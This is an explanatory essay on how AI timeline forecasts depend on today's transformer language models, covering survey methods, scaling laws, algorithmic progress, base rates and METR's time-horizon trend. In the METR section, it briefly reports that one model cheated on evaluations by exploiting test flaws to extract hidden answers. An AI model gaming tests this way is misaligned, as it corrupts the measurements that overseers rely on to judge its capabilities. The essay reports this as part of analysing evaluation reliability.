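# How AI timeline forecasts depend on current architectures, and how forecasters' disagreements break down

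## What timeline forecasts predict, and what counts as a current architecture

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, professional forecasters, online prediction platforms and AI companies make these forecasts, and governments use them to decide how soon to prepare. The dates differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. In the large survey of AI researchers that the review drew on, the estimate was 2047 for one event and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same.

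Some of this spread comes from forecasters' different assumptions about what kind of system will reach the predicted milestone. Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many forecasts extrapolate from the recent progress of these models, so they hold only if larger and better versions of the same kind of system can reach the milestone. Other forecasts rely on evidence that would still be partly relevant if a different kind of system had to come first. To judge a forecast, a reader therefore needs to know which event it dates and how much the technology could change before the forecaster would call it a different one.

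### Reading a forecast

A forecast given as a single year is shorthand for a probability distribution. The full forecast gives, for every year *t*, the probability F(*t*) that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year in which F(*t*) reaches 50%, and the 10% date is the year in which it reaches 10%. Someone who gives a 10% date of 2027 and a median of 2047 thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the event happens by 2027 and an even chance that it happens after 2047. The 10% date is often more useful than the median to people who have to be ready in time.

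The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. Timeline distributions usually have a long right tail, because an event can come only a few years sooner than expected but many decades later. This tail pulls the median past the mode. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, but the title stayed the same because 2027 was still his modal year. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a clarification from his group, several newspapers later compared his old modal year with a newer median and so overstated how far he had changed his mind.

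The dates published from surveys depend partly on how the answers are analysed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The published 50% year is where the average curve crosses 50%, which may not be the year a typical respondent would name. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

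Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For the same event, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The team did not know which format was more accurate and weighted them equally.

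Many forecasts are conditional: they give the probability of the event by some year on the assumption that something else holds. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". To get an unconditional forecast from a conditional one, a reader has to supply the missing case:

P(event by *t*) = P(A) × P(event by *t*, given A) + P(not A) × P(event by *t*, given not A)

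Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening by 2047 if science continues undisturbed and a 20% chance if it does not. For a reader who thinks undisturbed science is 90% likely, the unconditional chance is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%, so the assumption hardly matters. An assumption matters a great deal when it is doubtful, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the record of LLMs is assuming that LLMs suffice, often without saying so.

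### The events that forecasters date

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace this definition to Holden Karnofsky in 2016, and note that modellers often make it measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition is about effects on the economy and society, the date of transformative AI depends on how fast people adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do.

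Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level, but the term has no settled definition. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, does not call current systems AGI because they need so much more reading and computation than a person does. These researchers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

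The main event forecast in the surveys by Grace and her colleagues is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a far higher bar than doing most economically valuable work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a different definition of HLMI for a 2019 survey, in which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore refer to different events.

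The same researchers define full automation of labour as the point when, for every occupation, developers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a forecast that requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, just as they were for the HLMI question.

The automated coder is a narrower and nearer event. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, treats it as the full automation of coding and forecasts it separately from superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). In a later update, AI Futures Project made the test more precise. An AI passes if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could pass this test and still be unable to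 run a laboratory or a law firm.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows most clearly how much the choice of event matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Yet if occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

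The same gap appears in other rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the 50% point was 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for full automation. A fourth round, fielded in December 2024 and released in September 2026, gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

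Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that people may have read adoption into the occupations question despite the instruction. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Only the occupations question followed a series about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), which may have made respondents think of obstacles. The HLMI date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a shift that drew wide notice, but changing the wording of the question moves the date five times as far.

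Some disagreements disappear once both sides specify which event they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the start of its measurable effects on society. Electrification raised productivity across US manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may well spread faster, since software doesn't require rewiring factories. Even so, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

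### How today's models work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Since 2017 the standard design for these layers has been the transformer. Its characteristic operation, attention, lets the model weigh every earlier token in a passage when it processes the current one, so it can connect a pronoun near the end to a name near the beginning. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

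Training sets a model's parameters in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. From about 2022 the scores came largely from human preferences, and this training turned text predictors into usable chatbots. From 2024 developers also applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On problems with a checkable result, such as mathematics and code, training rewards the chains that end in a correct answer.

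Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pre-training, a common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's error and its size, data and compute. Sarma and colleagues point to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Hoffmann's team fitted an equation of this form:

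error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains at any scale, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. With exponents of about 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the middle term, and each further halving takes another tenfold increase. Because this pattern is regular, a developer can predict the error of a large model from a series of small ones. Predicting which jobs the model will be able to do also requires knowing how error relates to useful ability, and that relationship is much less certain.

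Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, if a result that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ this year, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that also uses four times as much training compute has twelve times the effective compute it had a year before. AI Futures Project bases its forecast on effective compute. It estimates how much an automated coder would need by using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

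The multiplication makes sense as long as old and new systems can be measured on the same scale. A different kind of learning system might have a steeper or flatter curve, and forecasters could not infer its position from the old curve.

### Four rungs of change

People who doubt that LLMs will reach AGI often say that LLMs are not enough. This claim can mean at least four things, depending on how fundamental a change they think AGI requires.

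| Rung | Example | What "LLMs are not enough" means here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A tweak to the transformer | Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only part of the network | The present design will fall short, but ordinary engineering will repair it |
| 2. A new training stage | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought (2024) | Predicting text is too little; the same network needs another kind of practice |
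| 3. A new architecture within deep learning | The transformer itself, when it displaced recurrent networks after 2017 | Many-layered neural networks can get there, but language models built on transformers cannot |
| 4. A system outside deep learning | A program that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, alone or joined to a neural network | Neural networks lack something that has to come from elsewhere |

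According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, two of the best-known sceptics hold different views: Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs (rung 3), while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else (rung 4). The essay compares the question to evolutionary descent, and to how far back LLMs and AGI share a common ancestor. For LeCun, that ancestor came after the start of modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010. For Marcus, some of AGI's ancestry lies outside deep learning altogether. A forecast that allowed only for LeCun's objection would therefore not address Marcus's.

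Rung 2 causes the most trouble in practice because the field has already reached it. A forecaster who said in 2023 that scaling up text prediction would never produce reliable reasoning could claim after 2024 that events had proved her right, since developers did add a new training stage. Her opponent could claim the same, since the network was still a transformer and progress continued. Both could be honest, because they had never agreed on what would prove either of them right.

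A workable definition of current architectures is transformer-based language models trained by prediction and then by reinforcement learning, together with further scaling and incremental improvement. This covers the first two rungs. A successor architecture is a learning system, whatever its name, different enough that today's scaling trends cannot be assumed to apply to it, which will normally mean rung 3 or 4. For example, if engineers replaced attention with an operation that needed less computation, and the new network still learned from the same text with its error falling along much the same curve, a forecast built on the old trends would still apply and the change would belong on rung 1. Forecasters can use a different definition as long as they state it.

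Without such a statement, even the answer to a direct question is ambiguous. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52.4% of them said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. One respondent may count the reinforcement learning of 2024 as a breakthrough of that size, while another may count only a move away from deep learning. People who think a breakthrough is needed may also expect it soon. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. The sample is small, so the poll is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

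### Three connected disputes

Once a forecaster has fixed the event and the rung, most of the remaining disagreement is about architecture (whether current architectures can reach the event without a successor), compute (how much training the event requires) and research automation (how far AI systems will do the work of AI research, and how much faster progress then becomes). An answer to one changes the others. If current architectures suffice, forecasters can estimate the compute required from the record of LLMs. Otherwise, they need another starting point, such as the human brain. A very large compute requirement leaves more years in which a successor might appear first. Automated research would speed up algorithmic progress, which lowers the training compute needed, and it could also shorten the search for a successor. But the first automated researchers will be LLMs, so anyone who doubts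 that LLMs can do original research has reason to expect less of this acceleration.

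## Which inputs to a forecast depend on the architecture

A forecaster who doubts that language models will reach AGI can still use much of what the field has learned from them. A forecast combines many numbers, such as the price of chips, the growth of spending and the speed at which models improve. A number depends on current architectures if the forecaster would have to change it on learning that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI.

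"Number" here means the value the forecast uses for future years, since news can't change past measurements. An input is dependent if a new kind of system would require the forecaster to discard it or measure it again, partly dependent if she would have to revise it, and independent if she could leave it alone.

| Input | Result of the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices | Independent | Computation was getting cheaper for decades before language models existed, though weak AI sales could slow chip development later |
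| Investment | Partly dependent | Revenue from current models, and the hope of more, pays for it |
| Scaling laws | Dependent | Researchers fitted the constants to transformers, and another design would have its own |
| Algorithmic progress | Partly dependent | Long-run averages include a past change of architecture, while recent rates mostly reflect improvements to transformers |
| Benchmark and time-horizon trends | Dependent | The recent points on these charts are language models |
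| Brain-based compute estimates | Independent | The amount of computation in a brain has nothing to do with language models, though turning it into a date requires other inputs from this table |
| Base rates from the history of technology | Independent | They come from other technologies and from the age of the field |
| Expert surveys | Partly dependent | Respondents watch language models, but many also have views about the alternatives |

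An input that depends on the architecture can still be a good guide. Sarma and colleagues single out compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws as having real predictive value. Scaling laws depend entirely on the architecture and investment depends partly on it, but as long as language models keep improving, both are probably more informative than a base rate.

By the same test, agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were unconnected. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, but survey respondents and market traders watch the same language models whose progress the compute-based models extrapolate. If progress in language models stalled, all three kinds of forecast would probably move to later dates. Sarma and colleagues treat the methods as independent when they argue that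 this consistency strengthens the signal.

### Indirect dependence

Investment forecasts depend on how well the current architecture does, even though spending figures aren't specific to transformers and the chips in a data centre can train other kinds of neural network. Companies pay for the next data centre because current models earn money, or because investors expect the next ones to earn more. If language models stopped improving, people would go on paying for the existing ones, but companies would no longer have a good reason to spend several times as much every year.

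The effect on a forecast could be large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. They put the gain from Moore's law, the regular improvement in chips, at 32 times in ten years, or about 1.4 times a year. At the faster rate, training compute grows a thousandfold in about five years. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, that would take about twenty years. The real slowdown would be less abrupt, because data centres under construction would still open and developers would move some of the money into the search for a successor.

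Current models also help with the research that improves them. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured this help inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If language models stopped improving, the help would continue at its present level, and a forecaster who had projected a growing speed-up would have to lower that projection.

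Inputs that depend on the architecture can also enter at the last step of a calculation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model based its compute requirements partly on the human brain, but it needed forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to reach a date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the model's largest error to its forecast of algorithmic progress.

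### What algorithmic progress consists of

A widely used 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

In an ablation study, they replaced the components of a modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The model had only 3.6 million parameters. Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, a newer activation function made it 1.17 times as efficient, and switching between common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%. Changing where the network rescales its internal values produced the largest single gain, 1.87 times.

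The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the design that came before transformers. When the team compared the two directly at this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient.

That older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. In a second set of experiments, the team trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. The part of the error above the minimum that any model can reach fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a lenient performance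 target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap works out to about 77 times. A transformer built from early components had an exponent of −0.089, so later refinements barely changed the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to a typical training budget for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale |
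|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is a ratio of logarithms. For example, the logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360. The rebalancing is the move from the scaling recipe of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The team calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the first recipe and then switched to the second. The last line of gains combines the refinements from the ablation experiments with a factor of two, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts layers.

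Excluding the change of architecture, the gain is 3.7 × 2.6, or about tenfold, all of it from after the transformer's invention in 2017. That is a gain of about 1.5 times a year over the six years to 2023, compared with 2.1 times a year for the full 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012.

The size of the gain depends on how much compute a developer has. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions may give a gain of only about 20 times, less than a decade of Moore's law. The measured yearly rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with no new inventions, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because each larger model gains more from the transformer's steeper curve. But these models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth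 rate against that baseline is zero.

Some of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress may therefore result from spending more on compute. If so, a fall in investment would cut both factors of effective compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that algorithms might improve much more slowly if developers could not keep scaling up training. However, he counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic as evidence against this.

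The figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the 6 × N × D rule, almost five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 budget. The team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curves to their measured position at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, and the architecture change and the rebalancing made up most of it in every version. Researchers have spent far longer learning to tune large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

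Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000 times, which is 6.5 times the 3,360. Better training data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small inventions may account for the difference, or the older estimate may be too high. Even if the whole difference arose after 2017, the rate within the transformer era would be about 2 times a year. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though each answer takes much more computation. These models are still transformers, so the rate for current architectures since 2023 is probably higher than 1.5 times a year.

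### Counting an architecture change once

The long-run rate of 2.1 times a year comes from a period that included only one gain as large as the transformer's, so a forecaster who projects that rate already assumes that such gains will keep arriving. If she adds a bonus for a successor architecture, she counts the change twice. Over eleven years, the long-run rate alone gives a gain of 3,360 times, and adding a successor as valuable as the transformer would raise this to about 1.2 million times.

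The opposite mistake is to present the transformer-era rate as a forecast of all algorithmic progress. That rate describes continued refinement of the present design, so it leaves out gains from any successor.

Either rate can work. With the long-run rate, she should add nothing for a new architecture. With the transformer-only rate, she has to estimate separately how likely a successor is, when it might come and how much it would gain. This takes more work, but it is better for finding out how far her forecast depends on language models, because the long-run rate doesn't separate progress within an architecture from progress due to a change of architecture. The long-run rate also rests on a single change of architecture in eleven years, which is very weak evidence of how often such changes happen. The rate would have been quite different if the window had opened in 2018.

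### METR's time-horizon trend

The best-known input that depends on the architecture is METR's series of time horizons. METR gives AI models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks while it times them. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

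*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, every 109 days by about 10, and every 89 days by about 17. A forecaster's choice of starting year and task set can therefore change her yearly growth factor fivefold. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure.

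The series depends on the architecture because each point on it is a language model, and it contains no sign of where the trend might end. METR finds that exponential growth fits the early data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise ever more steeply. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and METR warns that fitting such a curve to slightly different data would give very different ceilings, so the series can't show whether language models suffice.

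Even within current architectures, the faster slope since 2024 raises a question like the one about algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten links the change of slope to test-time compute, the long reasoning that came with the new training stage of 2024 (rung 2). A forecaster who projects the newer slope expects this stage to keep producing gains or others like it to follow. If she uses the slope since 2019 and adds a bonus for the next training stage, she risks double counting again.

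METR's tasks became too short to measure the newest models reliably before the trend levelled off. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff expected colleagues to struggle to build tasks long enough for the models of late 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A plateau at that height would have reflected the limit of the tasks and would not have been evidence that the models had reached theirs.

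METR (2026) also had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In some runs the model exploited flaws in the test to extract hidden answers, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

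METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

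This unevenness limits what forecasters can infer from the trend, even if they are sure that language models suffice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks their models complete in daily research work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's ordinary day of work.

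### Base rates

The forecasts least dependent on current architectures ignore language models. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, where AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

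Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, and nobody should have thought AGI that likely by 1957.

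He therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*X*, and AGI has failed to arrive for *n* years, his main version of the calculation reduces to:

P(AGI within the next *m* years) = *m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson thought *X* should be between 100 and 1,000. He based this range on how often serious scientific fields succeed when they try to build other ambitious technologies, and how often inventions transform work and society. With *X* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

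A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the compute used to train the largest systems. Because both were growing fast, these versions fit more trials into the same years, and Davidson's central estimates rose to 8% for researchers' work and 15% for compute. Unlike the version that counts calendar years, they are not fully independent of current architectures, because the success of current models pays for much of the growth in researchers and compute. Davidson combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, into an overall estimate of 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

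The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on the first-trial probability, which is a matter of judgement. Changing *X* from 1,000 to 100 raises the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from about 1% to 9%, and the historical comparisons are too loose to settle which value is right. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the framework useless, arguing that AI research never had a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that the trials need not be real, because the framework is just a convenient way to spread probability over the total time or effort that AGI might require. This defends the form of the calculation, but the choice of *X* is still subjective.

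Another drawback of this independence is that the calendar-year version ignores what AI systems have learned to do. If AGI on Davidson's definition has not arrived by the end of 2026, then *n* is 70, and the formula with *X* = 300 gives a 2.6% chance for the ten years to 2036. The estimate made at the end of 2020 was 4%. In the formula, the six years between these estimates count only as six more failures, even though language models learned to write software and solve research problems in mathematics during that time.

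## Estimating whether current architectures are enough

A forecast based on the past progress of language models holds only if they can reach the event being forecast, while a forecast based on a base rate doesn't depend on this. The sufficiency probability, *p*, is the chance that current architectures can get there without a successor. If *p* is 90%, trends in scaling and time horizons should dominate the forecast, but if it is 20%, those trends mostly describe a technology that another will overtake.

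New training stages count as part of current architectures, so someone who thinks today's methods need large additions can still choose a high *p*.

### Enough for what?

People who ask whether language models are enough often merge two questions: whether the models can automate AI research and whether they can become superintelligent. The answers can differ because language models might automate research and then invent a different system that becomes superintelligent.

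Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the chances that scaling language models would lead to AGI and to superintelligence in a 2025 comment on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay that predicts a sudden leap to superintelligence by a new kind of AI. By AGI, Greenblatt meant the full automation of AI research and development. He gave about a 65% chance that, if AGI arrives before 2035, it will have come from scaling language models, including with reinforcement learning on top. He guessed a 30% chance that superintelligence would be made basically by scaling language models. Both figures were tentative. He could not easily imagine moving the 65% above 90% or below 30%, and he was more confused about superintelligence.

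If both estimates share the 2035 condition, language models that automate research have a 46% chance (30/65) of also being scaled into superintelligence. The other 35 points of the 65% are cases where they automate research but a different system becomes superintelligent. Quoting only the 30% would make Greenblatt sound sceptical about automated research, and quoting only the 65% would hide his doubts about what comes afterwards.

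The 2035 condition matters too. AGI is more likely to come early if language models suffice, so assuming an early arrival raises the share of cases in which they do. Let *a* be the chance of AGI before 2035 if language models suffice, and *b* the chance if they don't. Then:

P(language models suffice, given AGI before 2035) = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Greenblatt did not give values for *a* and *b*. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 30%, a conditional estimate of 65% corresponds to a *p* of 41%. If *b* is 50% instead, *p* is 54%. Anyone who uses the 65% directly in an unconditional forecast is therefore probably overestimating language models.

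### Arguments that language models will fall short

Arguing for a lower *p* means showing that language models lack some ability, that the event requires it, and that no further training or engineering will supply it. Critics often have good evidence that the ability is missing, but much less evidence that the current approach can't supply it.

AI systems seem to need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, a magazine about AI, the writer recalls learning to drive in 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the writer would have covered 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads. This comparison overstates the gap,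 because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Waymo's system isn't a language model, but language models also train on far more text than anyone could read.

AI systems may not need to learn as efficiently as people do to automate AI research. Examples of code and mathematics are plentiful, and programs can generate new exercises and check the answers. A developer also pays for training only once and can then run thousands of copies, whereas every human researcher has to learn the field separately. Inefficient learning is a bigger handicap where examples are scarce and can't be generated, as in starting a new kind of business, so it should lower *p* more for superintelligence than for automated research.

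A related complaint is that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. A person who fails at one step of a long project can try again, get better at it and still have the skill a year later. A language model's parameters stay fixed after release, so it can retain what it learns from practice only in its current context or in notes it saves.

Engineers work around this with longer contexts, better notes and frequent retraining. Nobody has shown that these methods are good enough for a year-long research project. If they aren't, it might be enough to keep updating a transformer's parameters while it works. That would be a new training stage, like the reinforcement learning of 2024, and would leave *p* unchanged. A forecaster who thinks continual learning is essential should lower *p* only by the chance that it requires a different kind of learning system.

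Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects human-level AI to require a different system. Before leaving the company in 2025, he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract description that omits unimportant detail, and makes predictions at that level instead of predicting every word or pixel. The aim is a world model, an internal representation of how actions lead to consequences, which would let a system simulate a plan before acting.

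A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. According to Transformer, such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. The robot is evidence that LeCun's approach can work, but it is little evidence about whether language models will fail. To argue that they will, LeCun needs to explain why they keep improving at tasks with many steps. They are still often unreliable at such tasks, but METR's time horizons have grown for years without levelling off.

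Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says that AI has now returned to an age of research. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that models generalise dramatically worse than people, doing very well on tests but then making elementary mistakes in ordinary use. He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing, so high test scores alone can't refute him.

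Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are reliable close to their training examples and fail unpredictably further away. METR's finding that models did worse where success required judgement fits this view. But the cause could also be a shortage of suitable training, since developers have concentrated on tasks that a program can score and may not yet have found a good way to train for the others. In that case, the gap should shrink as developers learn to score a wider range of work. If the cause is weak generalisation, more training will help only in the areas it covers.

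Byrnes bases his case on the human brain. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, and notes that the whole brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. People used this one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. An algorithm with these abilities must therefore exist, although nobody has worked out how to program it. Byrnes thinks that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects their successor to need very little of either.

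This is a strong argument that another route exists, but it leaves open whether language models can get there too. Byrnes believes they will never scale to superintelligence, but he says he isn't arguing for that in the essay. The brain lowers *p* less directly, because *p* also depends on which approach reaches the event first. If someone discovered the brain's algorithm in 2028, it could overtake language models that would have reached the event in 2032.

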